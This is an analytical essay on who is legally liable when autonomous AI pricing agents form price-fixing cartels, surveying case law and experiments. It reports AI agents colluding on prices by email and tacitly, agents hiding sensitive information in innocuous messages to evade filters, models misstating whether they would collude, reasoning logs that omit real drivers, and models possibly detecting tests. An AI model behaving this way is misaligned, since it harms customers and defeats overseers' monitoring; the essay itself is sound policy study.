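American companies can be guilty of antitrust crimes that their managers forbade. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972). Hotels and other businesses in Portland, Oregon, formed an association to attract conventions. It asked suppliers for one per cent of their sales to member hotels, and the hotels agreed to buy less from suppliers that did not pay. One hotel's manager twice told its purchasing agent to stay out of this boycott. The purchasing agent threatened a supplier anyway, out of dislike for the supplier's representative. A jury convicted the company that ran the hotel, and the appeals court upheld the conviction.

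The court held that a company is generally liable under the Sherman Act for what its agents do within the scope of their employment, even if they disobey express instructions. It reasoned that owners press managers for profit, managers press staff, and antitrust violations are a likely result. Under that pressure, staff are unlikely to take a general instruction to obey the law seriously, and the company keeps the profit if they break the law. The court thought Congress wanted companies to answer for "those to whom they choose to delegate the conduct of their affairs". This reasoning applies at least as well to Vendings and Stuff, which delegated the whole business to its AI agent and gave it no goal except profit.

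However, the court was writing about people. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often follow, took the position in 2006 that a computer program cannot be an agent in law and is only an instrument of the person who uses it. The court's reasoning also has a gap when applied to software. In *Hilton*, the purchasing agent meant to take part in the boycott and the court attributed that intent to the company, but no employee at Vendings and Stuff meant to do anything unlawful. Courts have sometimes combined what several employees knew and treated it as the company's knowledge, but here no employee knew anything about the cartel.

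Civil liability goes further. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the defendant was a non-profit body that published safety codes for boilers. A vice-president of the dominant maker of a boiler safety device sat on one of the society's subcommittees. He and the subcommittee's chairman arranged for the society to issue a letter that in effect declared a new competitor's device unsafe. The dominant maker's sales staff used the letter to scare off customers, and the competitor eventually sold its assets for salvage value. The society argued that it should be liable only if it had approved the scheme or the two men had meant to benefit it.

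The Court disagreed, because the men had apparent authority. The society had put them in a position where outsiders would reasonably believe they spoke for it. Apparent authority depends on what a company shows outsiders, so whether the speaker is a person may matter less. A rival that receives an offer about prices from a company's own email account has good reason to think the company sent it. But the comparison is imperfect, because the society's letter misled customers, whom the law was meant to protect, while only the other members of a cartel rely on its emails.

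In *Hydrolevel*, the Court reasoned that if the society were liable only for acts it had approved, it could avoid liability by making sure it never found out what its agents did, and would have a reason to supervise them as little as possible. Excusing Vendings and Stuff because nobody read the emails would create the same incentive.

### The software as the company's tool

A plaintiff could avoid agency law by arguing that the AI agent is a tool. If a company sets up a machine to send letters, the company has sent the letters. On this view, Vendings and Stuff wrote the emails and raised the prices itself, and no one has to decide whether software can be an employee.

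The company would reply that people do not intend everything their tools do, and that a cartel nobody asked for is a malfunction. Some academic work supports this kind of defence. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, the economist Joseph Harrington (2018) argued that section 1 does not cover collusion by programs that choose pricing rules without human intervention, and proposed a way to make it unlawful. But he was mainly concerned with programs that learn to keep prices high without exchanging promises, whereas the Arena agents did exchange them. The law usually judges a promise by how it appears to the other party.

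Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that the law has always used intent as a practical way to allocate responsibility, and that courts can do the same with AI agents without deciding whether the agents have minds. They give the example of *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had been joking. His private thoughts did not matter because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he was selling.

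That approach suits price fixing. A cartel works because each member raises its price believing that the others are committed. An email from the AI agent of Vendings and Stuff creates that belief whether or not anyone at the company has read it, and customers pay the higher price either way. A civil court would therefore probably attribute the agreement to the company, most simply by treating the software as its tool. The result is not certain, because neither *Hilton* nor *Hydrolevel* involved a scheme that no human had joined, and a defendant could argue that a "conscious commitment" requires at least one human.

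### Criminal intent

Criminal liability is much harder to establish than civil liability. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard makers had checked with one another what prices they were offering customers. The trial judge told the jury to presume that the companies had intended to affect prices if their exchanges had that effect. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this instruction and held that the prosecution must prove intent. Prosecutors can do this by showing that defendants knew the probable consequences of their actions, but the Court said that recklessness and negligence "have no place" in judging this kind of business decision. The ruling did not change the standard for civil liability.

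In a footnote, the Court distinguished the intent to make an agreement from the intent to achieve the agreement's object, and said it was discussing only the second. The defendant in *United States v. Thomas J. Gillen* (1979) argued that *Gypsum* required proof of a separate intent to restrain trade. The appeals court upheld his conviction because he had knowingly joined a conspiracy to fix prices. The trial judge had found that Gillen knew and approved of what an associate agreed to at meetings with competitors. *Gillen* does not support a case against the manager of Vendings and Stuff, who never intended to make an agreement.

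The company itself is in a less secure position. Glad cited a 2023 article by Aslihan Asil and Thomas Wollmann, which concluded that criminal liability is probable if an AI tool communicates with a competitor's pricing manager. That conversation includes at least one human, whereas the Arena cartels had none. To convict Vendings and Stuff, a court would have to find intent in the software and then attribute it to the company. In *Gypsum*, the Court said that judges should resolve doubts about the reach of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and it worried that harsh rules would deter businesses from lawful conduct. Price fixing is clearly unlawful, but using an AI agent to run a shop is lawful. A conviction on these facts looks unlikely under current law.

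### Employees and contractors in EU law

Under EU law, a company is liable for anticompetitive conduct by anyone authorised to act for it, even if its senior managers don't know about it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The rule for outside contractors is more lenient, so liability for an AI agent's conduct may depend on whether the agent is more like a contractor or someone authorised to act for the company.

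The leading case on contractors is *VM Remonts* (2016). The law firm Steptoe's *We're Not Together* describes the facts. Three companies bid to supply food to kindergartens in the Latvian city of Jūrmala. One of them sent its draft bid to a legal adviser, which passed it to a subcontractor. The subcontractor was also preparing the other two bids, without telling the first company. One of its employees used the first company's prices to set the second bid about five per cent lower, and the third about five per cent below the second.

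The Court of Justice held that a contractor offering services independently on a market is a separate undertaking, so its client is not automatically liable for what the contractor does. The client is liable if the contractor was in fact working under its direction or control, if the client knew of the anticompetitive aims and intended to contribute to them, or if the client could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and was prepared to accept the risk. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Wathelet, had proposed a stricter rule, under which the client would be liable unless it could prove it had taken precautions.

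An AI agent that a company runs for itself looks more like an employee. It has no business of its own and sells nothing to anyone else, so the Court's reason for treating contractors separately does not apply. In its guidelines, the European Commission likewise compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or a consultant working under a firm's "direction or control", and concludes that the firm is liable (quoted in *Agentic AI*, by the Linklaters lawyers Prompers, Ford and colleagues). The guidelines do not bind the EU courts, but if the courts agree with them, Vendings and Stuff would be liable in Europe even though its manager knew nothing.

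The contractor test would matter if the company rented a finished agent from a vendor that wrote the prompt and ran the system. Steptoe notes that control depends on how much freedom the contractor has and on the organisational, economic and legal links between the two businesses. A company that sets the agent's goal and can change its instructions at any time probably has control. A company that can only switch the service on and off may not, and its liability would then depend on what it knew or could foresee.

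The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells criticises the condition about foreseeable risk in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability*. He points out that the Court took it from *Anic*, where the company had attended cartel meetings and could judge from them what the other members would do. A client that never met its contractor's contacts has no such basis, so Sanchez-Graells thinks any finding that it should have foreseen the collusion would be speculation. The objection is weaker for AI agents, because Andon Labs has published how often several AI models have formed cartels, while a company that hires a consultant usually cannot look up such a record.

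It may be just as hard to establish what the company knew. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a booking platform sent travel agencies a message capping their discounts. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, the Court held that judges could presume an agency was taking part from the moment it knew of the message. If only an AI agent had opened the message, a court would have to decide whether the agency knew of it, and the strict rule for employees suggests that it did.

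### A duty to prevent foreseeable collusion

The American antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp wrote in *Algorithmic price fixing*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, that liability for algorithmic collusion "depends on what the human participants agreed to do". On that test Vendings and Stuff is not liable, because its human manager agreed to nothing. A reader's comment raised a similar case, in which companies simply tell their AI agents to maximise profit, and the agents communicate and learn that competing on price is unprofitable. Hovenkamp replied that if such collusion is foreseeable, "the human operator has a duty to prevent it", and that failing to do so is actionable. He was not prepared to say whether the per se rule or the rule of reason should apply.

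The post and the reply are consistent if the duty is a rule of attribution, so that an operator who fails to prevent foreseeable collusion becomes a party to its agent's agreement. The per se rule should then apply, as it does to other price-fixing agreements. If the wrong is instead carelessness in deploying the agent, section 1 does not obviously cover it, and the rule of reason seems more natural. The choice could decide the case, because under the rule of reason customers would struggle to prove that three vending machines on a busy street had harmed competition.

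Schwartz (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, would impose a similar duty outside antitrust law, a duty of care owed by users of "gullible" pricing algorithms, which can reliably collude by accident. Schwartz argues that antitrust law cannot reach these algorithms without threatening useful business conduct. That concern has less force when agents agree on prices by email, since a business has no legitimate reason to let its agent do that.

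The effect of a duty based on foreseeability would depend on which model a business deployed. After the 2026 tests, a business using Claude Fable 5 would struggle to argue that a cartel was unforeseeable. A business using GPT-5.5, which never joined a cartel in those tests, would have a better argument. A court would also have to decide how much of this research the owner of a few vending machines should have read.

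The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has made it harder for businesses there to plead ignorance. In *AI and collusion*, a post of 4 March 2026, it warned that AI systems told to maximise profit may learn to coordinate even if no human intends it. It told businesses they must understand the technology they rely on, and suggested they test their prompts and include explicit constraints against collusion. The CMA did not say whose agreement it would be if two autonomous agents made one. In a market investigation, however, it can remedy coordination between businesses without establishing that they reached an understanding, though such investigations are slow and do not lead to fines for the coordination.

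Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue more generally that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. They propose that the law treat an AI program as having intended any reasonably foreseeable result. Where the law would require knowledge or purpose from a human, it should instead ask whether the people who designed and used the program behaved reasonably. The foreseeability rule would easily cover an email proposing a $2.15 price floor, because higher prices are its obvious consequence.

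The second rule conflicts with *Gypsum*, at least in criminal cases. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law considers mental states mainly to protect human liberty, and software has no liberty to protect. But the defendant facing prison would be human, and *Gypsum* requires intent partly to keep businesses from becoming too cautious. Ayres and Balkin developed their theory for defamation and copyright, and it applies better to civil antitrust cases than to criminal ones.

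Gervais and Nay think it is a mistake to say that AI cannot have intentions, and they cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of that view. Vendings and Stuff would probably have to compensate its customers under either approach, because Gervais and Nay would attribute the AI agent's conduct to the deployer by analogy with employees, while Ayres and Balkin would hold the deployer to an objective standard. For criminal law, Gervais and Nay suggest targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences, but *Gypsum* rules out recklessness under the Sherman Act, so Congress would have to create a new offence.

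Both theories assume there is a deployer to pursue. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no identifiable human in that position. This should be rare in price fixing, because somebody usually collects the money. It could happen if the agent's owner were a limited liability company run by an AI system without continuous human oversight. Gervais and Nay say such companies are already lawful in several US states. Customers could sue the company, but prosecutors would have no human officeholder to question.

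### Legal duties for the AI itself

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them, and that developers should design the agents to obey the law. It proposes giving AI agents legal duties but not the rights of a legal person. In the case of Vendings and Stuff, this would fill the gap left by *Hilton*, because an AI agent with its own duty not to fix prices would be a wrongdoer whose breach a court could attribute to the company.

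*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether it is workable to give AI agents legal duties without legal personhood. Spanish law already recognises certain entities without legal personality, which suggests that such duties are possible in principle. The paper also examines technical limits. The Arena tests illustrate one, since Fable 5 readily recognised price fixing as illegal but sometimes did it anyway. If an agent can state a duty but does not reliably follow it, the law would have to back that duty with penalties on someone else.

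O'Keefe has also warned against relying only on the deployer's liability, in a post called "Don't Rely on Vicarious Liability" from an earlier series also titled *Law-Following AI*. One good reason is that damages do not deter a company that cannot pay them or does not expect anyone to notice the cartel. Support for the alternative, law-following AI, remains cautious. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call it a "plausibly desirable" form of AI in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

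### When the manager is liable

The defendant in *United States v. Wise* (1962) was an officer of a company accused of fixing milk prices in the Kansas City area. The U.S. Supreme Court held that officers can be prosecuted, even when acting for their company, if they knowingly take part in an illegal agreement by authorising it, ordering it or helping to carry it out.

The word "knowingly" protects the manager of Vendings and Stuff only while they are unaware of the price agreement. Suppose in March they read in the agent's weekly summary that all three machines are holding to the agreed $2.15. If they leave the agent running, a prosecutor could argue that from then on they were helping to carry out the agreement. They would be safer if they stopped the agent, told the rivals that the deal was over and called a lawyer.

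A manager who suspects a cartel and avoids finding out also risks liability. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning of it. A manager who read about the Arena cartels, thought their own agent was probably doing the same and switched off its message archive could meet that test. Merely failing to read the archive would not be enough.

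Some US statutes do punish managers who fail to prevent a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. But in *Gypsum*, the Court distinguished antitrust from food safety, reasoning that society loses little if food companies are too careful. American antitrust law therefore treats an inattentive manager more leniently than an inattentive company, which gives the manager some reason not to check for violations.

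The UK deals with such managers partly through disqualification. Its criminal cartel offence requires an individual to agree with another person, so the manager of Vendings and Stuff would not have committed it. But a court can disqualify a director for up to fifteen years if their company broke competition law and their conduct makes them unfit to manage a company. In judging whether they are unfit, the court can consider whether they ought to have known of the breach.

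### When the developer is liable

Anyone bringing an antitrust case against the developer would have to show that it joined the cartel or knowingly helped it. Glad said that the engineers, data scientists and product managers behind a pricing tool could face personal liability if their own conduct is unlawful. That risk is realistic for someone who builds an agent to coordinate prices. But a company that trains a general-purpose model usually doesn't know which customers compete with one another or what their agents have agreed.

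The developer may know that its model tends to form cartels, as Anthropic knows about several of its models, but such general knowledge is probably not enough to make it liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided and abetted an attack merely by knowing that terrorists used their services. Liability required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. EU law can reach outsiders who help a cartel, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *AC-Treuhand* (2015), but the consultancy in that case had organised the cartel's meetings and knew their purpose.

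Negligence would not require such knowledge. Ayres and Balkin would require designers to test their systems, build in safeguards and update the systems as new problems appear. Each company's duty would depend on its role. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that developers should not escape liability just because the exact way an AI agent caused harm was new or obscure. But the article concerns personal injury, whereas an overcharge is a purely financial loss, which negligence law seldom covers.

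If courts extended negligence this far, published test results would count against the developer because they show that it could foresee the problem. They would also warn deployers and help the developer show that it took care. Courts would need to give real weight to the warning and the evidence of care, or developers would have a reason to stop publishing such tests.

### What reasoning logs can prove

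Glad expects automation to make cartels easier to prosecute because the paper trail "multiplies". Every query to a pricing assistant leaves a log, and every settings change has a timestamp. More people can see these records than would know about a traditional cartel, and any of them might report the price fixing. In January 2026, the department paid its first whistleblower reward, of $1 million, over bid rigging in online car auctions.

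The most valuable records for proving a person's intent are those that show who wrote the prompt, who opened the weekly summary and who changed the settings after reading it. The AI agent's written reasoning can show what its emails meant, but not that a manager knew about them. If the agent wrote, in reasoning that nobody read, that the collusion was holding perfectly, a prosecutor could use this as excellent evidence of the cartel but not of the manager's intent.

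The agent's logged reasoning could help prove the company's state of mind if a court is willing to attribute that reasoning to the company. The log would probably be admissible in an American court. The federal hearsay rule covers statements by people, so it generally does not apply to output that software generates by itself, but the party using the log must show that it is genuine.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested in 2025 whether models' written reasoning included the hints they used to answer questions, and found that it usually did not. A log of an agent's reasoning that contains no mention of collusion is therefore weak evidence that the agent acted independently. A log that shows the agent planning a price agreement shortly before it emails the proposal is more convincing, because the email corroborates it. Plaintiffs may also have to obtain the full reasoning from the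 developer, since some developers show their customers only a summary.

### A ban on collusion in the prompt

The manager of Vendings and Stuff could have instructed the agent in its prompt not to make any agreement with competitors on prices. That instruction would be useful evidence of the manager's personal innocence, unless other records showed that the manager knew the agent was ignoring it.

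It would do much less for the company. The hotel in *Hilton* had twice given its purchasing agent a clear order, but the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot clear itself with instructions unless it enforces them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". An instruction in a prompt would not meet that standard if nobody checked that the agent followed it. Prompers and colleagues warn that agents may treat an instruction to obey antitrust law as secondary to their main goal of making a profit. They add that the European Commission and the CMA do not reduce a company's fine because it had a compliance programme. The Justice Department does consider such programmes, and since November 2024 its guidance to prosecutors has included questions about how companies manage the antitrust risks of AI. The law firm DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026) reads Glad's speech as confirming that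 this guidance stayed in place after the change of administration.

In the EU, if the contractor test applied, a ban on collusion would suggest that the company was not prepared to accept the risk, but it would also prove that the company had foreseen it. The company's position would be much better if it had also checked the messages and acted on what it found.

*Hilton* may require more of a company that uses software than of one that relies on staff, because software is easier to control. A hotel cannot stop its purchasing agent from picking up a telephone, but Vendings and Stuff could block its AI agent from emailing competitors, or require a person to approve each message to them, at almost no cost. A court deciding whether the company did enough would probably ask why it had not done so.

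Blocking some messages and filtering others might not be enough. The CMA cites experiments by Motwani and colleagues in which AI agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. A deployer that lets its agent write to competitors, even about harmless subjects, would have to monitor the agent's prices as well as its emails.

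## AI agents that match prices without communicating

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight AI agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. After Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed the prices.

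The private messages would be evidence of an express cartel, like the emails in Vending-Bench Arena. The matched prices are harder to classify. Anthropic calls them collusion but does not report how high they were. Sellers with the same costs can also arrive at the same price by competing hard, since nobody can charge more than the others if customers always choose the cheapest seller. To tell collusion from competition, one has to know how far the price exceeds the competitive level and why nobody undercuts it.

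### How rivals keep prices high without agreeing

Rivals collude tacitly when they hold prices above the competitive level by reacting to one another, without an agreement. This works only if they compete repeatedly. A seller can gain customers by cutting its price today, but it may decide not to if it expects its rivals to cut theirs tomorrow.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple market that many later experiments have copied. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to supply. Most customers prefer the cheaper product, and some buy neither if both are expensive. Suppose there are 1,000 potential customers a day. If each firm chooses the price that earns it the most profit that day, given the other's price, each charges about $1.47 and earns $223. A single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92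 for each product and earn $337 on each.

Both firms would be better off at $1.92, but each has a reason to undercut. A firm that drops to about $1.66 while its rival stays at $1.92 earns about $410 that day, $73 more than the $337 it earns when both charge $1.92. If the rival then goes back to $1.47 for good, the firm that undercut earns $223 a day, $114 less than if both had stayed at $1.92.

Whether cheating is profitable depends on how patient the firm is. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, the value today of a dollar received in the next period. The future losses are worth $114 × δ / (1 − δ) today, which outweighs the $73 gain once δ is above about 0.39. A business that changes its prices daily has a δ very close to 1, so the threat of retaliation should easily deter it from cheating. A much shorter punishment can also work if the firms return to the high price afterwards.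 The firms don't have to communicate for this to work, because each only has to expect the other to respond this way.

Researchers compare experiments with a profit-gain index:

index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when firms earn what they would under competition ($223 a day in this example) and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would ($337 a day). In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, the average profit was equivalent to about $320 a day, so the index was (320 − 223) / (337 − 223), or 0.85.

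### Programs that learned by trial and error

The firms in that experiment used Q-learning, an older kind of AI. Each program kept a table estimating its long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous round. It began by choosing prices at random, corrected the estimates as profits came in, and gradually settled on the prices with the highest estimates. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate.

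Calvano and colleagues found that the programs punished a price cut for a limited time and then gradually returned to the high price. The index fell to 0.16 when the programs put little weight on the future (a δ of 0.35). It was also low when they had no memory of past prices and so could not punish price cuts. Both results suggest that the threat of retaliation kept prices high, as the theory predicts.

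The programs learned too slowly for a real business to let them experiment with its prices. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds before their behavior stabilized, which is more than 2,000 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day.

Some evidence from real markets comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), who studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports their main finding that, in local markets with two firms, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did. This fits tacit collusion, which one firm cannot sustain alone. However, the researchers had no record of which stations used the software and had to infer it from sudden changes in how the stations priced. The study also predates the use of language models for pricing.

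### Language models given ordinary instructions

Language models don't need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the rival was also software. Prices still rose well above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues later got similar results with the much newer GPT-5.2.

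The wording of the prompt made a large difference to prices, even between two versions that would not look suspicious to a judge. One version included a repeated instruction not to do anything to undermine profitability, and agents given it earned close to monopoly profits. The other stated that a lower price usually sells more, and agents given it charged less, though still above the competitive level.

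Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices up. They rewound the simulation to an earlier round, replaced the agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. On average, it raised its price by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Using a sentence about undercutting the competitor instead lowered the price by about as much. So concern about price wars was at least part of the reason the agents kept prices up.

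A shopkeeper could easily be unaware that a pricing agent might collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not. If several shopkeepers accepted that answer and switched on the agent, their customers might still pay close to the monopoly price, even though none of the shopkeepers had made an agreement or wanted one.

### Markets in which the agents differ

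Real competitors will probably use different models, prompts and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these differences matter, mostly with agents running on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which it was to maximise profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
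|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and data between sellers more than halved the price increase, and five sellers hardly colluded. But three sellers raised prices further than two did, although they took longer to do it. A difference in model size did not help customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a Q-learning program, and prices stayed within 8 per cent of the competitive level.

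Lee mixed the cheapest model from each of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a market with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, the average profit-gain index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. It was −0.15 for GPT, but the GPT sellers charged an average of 2.62, above the monopoly price of 2.05, and so drove customers away. An authority that looked only at profits would mistake this for a competitive market.

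Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had the highest index, 0.92, while markets with one seller of each kind had an index of only 0.02. Lee traces the differences to the sellers' opening prices, which were 3.00 for every Gemini seller and 2.50 for every Claude seller. Prices fell for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped moving, so markets that started higher tended to stay higher. The evidence for most of the individual combinations is weak, because Lee compared seven of them and few of the differences remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

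Lee's results also make it harder to decide whom to hold liable. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers kept prices high but charged about six cents more than the DeepSeek sellers, who took more of the customers and the profit. A law would therefore punish a different company depending on whether it targeted the one that led on price or the one that only followed but gained more.

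### Whether anyone enforces the high price

A high price does not prove that anyone would punish a seller for cutting it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, for example by 10 per cent, and comparing the rival's next price with its price in the original. Even a rival that maximises only its current profit would lower its own price by 29 to 44 per cent of the cut. Punishment is a stronger response than that, which makes the cut unprofitable.

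Q-learning programs punished a price cut by lowering their own prices 1.3 times as much. Of nine language-model agents that set prices from a prompt alone, only one punished a cut. That agent, GPT-5.2 in the set-up that Fish and colleagues had used, matched the cut in full, although only two of its eight sessions had reached cartel-like prices. The others mostly followed rules of thumb. Some changed their relative prices when Tran and Yu multiplied every cost and price by ten, a change that should not affect the relative prices of a seller that understands its market.

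Lee similarly found that, once prices had settled, Gemini sellers cut their price after only 22 per cent of new undercuts and Claude sellers after 18 per cent.

These results cast doubt on part of Fish and colleagues' evidence for a pattern of reward and punishment. The researchers inferred the pattern partly from rivals' prices moving together, but Tran and Yu point out that prices also move together when firms maximise only current profit. The planted sentences are better evidence, but only that agents try to avoid price wars, which their rivals might never start.

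Whether the agents punish price cuts matters for the remedy. If they don't, a seller with a better model or a new entrant could cut its price and keep the customers it gained, so the high price might not last. Competition is much less likely to return by itself if the agents do retaliate.

### What the agents' reasoning reveals

Investigators might hope to detect tacit collusion by reading what the agents write before they set a price. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared the written reasoning of nine models with their pricing. They identified the factors named in each model's reasoning and used statistical tests to estimate which factors influenced its prices. They also checked whether models that wrote about cooperating or competing then priced accordingly.

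Models that explained their pricing accurately did not necessarily price competitively. In markets with two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a profit-gain index of 0.98. It was open about its intention to cooperate but gave a poor account of what drove its prices. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of any model, yet its index was 0.56. An auditor who looked for gaps between stated reasoning and behaviour would have passed GPT-5 and might have missed the collusion.

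Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the agents' reasoning cannot be the only safeguard, which seems right. Monitoring still has some use, because a reader would have noticed Sonnet's cooperative language. But such language can also lead to false alarms. In Lee's experiment, half of the markets with only DeepSeek sellers settled near the competitive price, yet the agents there described the result as tacit collusion.

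### Why parallel pricing is lawful

Suppose Vendings and Stuff's AI agent and its two rivals never communicate. Each watches the others' prices, and all three settle at $2.15, although competition would have produced $1.80. In the United States, customers who sued for price fixing would almost certainly lose, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that parallel conduct is not an agreement.

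In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a cinema in a Baltimore suburb asked the major film distributors for new releases, and each refused. The US Supreme Court held that their similar behaviour did not by itself establish an agreement, even if each knew what the others were doing. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), it described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made such cases harder to bring. Customers complained that the regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Court ordered the case dismissed because the complaint described parallel conduct without enough facts to suggest an agreement. Plaintiffs normally get access to a defendant's records only after their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Customers who knew only that three machines charged $2.15 would therefore probably never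 get to read the agents' prompts or logs.

The plus factors that plaintiffs usually rely on would also be less useful here, because holding a price at $1.92 is rational even for a company acting alone if it expects its rival to retaliate against a cut.

Even the word "collusion" in a company's records may not prove an agreement. In the *Text Messaging* litigation (2015), four mobile phone companies had raised their prices in step, and an executive at one had called its increase "colusive" in an email. Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, ruled for the companies because the evidence was as consistent with tacit collusion as with an agreement. A court would presumably treat an AI agent's note that it was colluding tacitly the same way.

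The usual reason for this rule is that a court could not sensibly order companies to ignore their rivals. Donald Turner, later head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, made this argument in 1962, and Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, repeated it in *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988). Breyer considered such pricing undesirable, but asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The alternative would be for judges to set the prices themselves.

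Sellers can still communicate through prices. In 1992, the Justice Department accused eight airlines of negotiating through a shared database of fares. An airline would post a future increase, watch how the others reacted, and change or withdraw it before any passenger had paid it. The airlines settled. If AI agents used a public board like Anthropic's to post prices that no customer could pay, a court might find an agreement in the postings. Matching prices that customers are paying is different, because a seller has to display those prices to sell anything.

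European law reaches much the same result. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation, and tacit collusion by software is another explanation. Article 102 can apply to companies that are jointly dominant, so the European Commission could in theory challenge the high price as an abuse. It would have to prove joint dominance and an unfair price, and it has rarely brought such cases. The UK authorities have more options, since they can open a market investigation.

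### A ban on certain pricing rules

Joseph Harrington thinks the practical objection fails for software. When people set prices, their plans for responding to rivals exist only in their heads. A court cannot observe those plans, so it looks for communication between the companies. A program's pricing rule is stored in a computer, where investigators can examine it and a court can order the company to change it. This gives an answer to Breyer's question, because an order could specify how the program may respond to rivals' prices.

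Harrington would make it illegal per se to use a pricing rule that has certain features, whether or not the companies had agreed on anything. The obvious candidates are features that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for cuts. He suggested identifying the features by running simulated markets and comparing the rules that emerge when prices are high with those that emerge when prices are competitive. Researchers would then ban the suspect features in the simulation and check that the ban lowers prices without making the programs worse at their ordinary job. Investigators could apply the law by reading a company's code, or by feeding invented prices into the program and recording what it charges.

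He published this in 2018, before companies could hand pricing to a language model. Such a model has no short pricing rule that anyone can read, and the experiments by Fish and colleagues show how little one can tell from the prompt. The second method, testing, would still work in principle. Tran and Yu's forced price cuts are a version of it, and they suggest drawing the line at a response stronger than current profit alone would justify.

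The tests would be noisy. When Tran and Yu ran identical copies of a market with OpenAI's models, the copies gave the same answer in only 23 to 45 per cent of calls. Investigators would therefore need to repeat each test many times. A model might also detect that it was being tested and behave differently.

The ban on punishment could also miss much of the problem, because most agents in Tran and Yu's study charged high prices without punishing anyone. Yet it might affect an ordinary shop that promises to match any competitor's price, since its software would match each cut in full. Economists have long suspected that such promises can keep prices up, but banning them outright would also ban a common way of competing.

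If a court did find an unlawful rule, it could order the company to change the prompt or to withhold some data from the agent. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that restricting data on rivals' past prices could work well. But a seller that cannot see its rivals' prices will also be slow to respond to their price cuts.

### Audits of pricing data

Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) that regulators examine pricing data instead of the pricing program. Their test measures how much more a seller could have earned by consistently replacing a price it charged with some other price, given its rivals' prices at the time. This missed profit is called "regret". A seller with little regret passes because it was responding well to its market.

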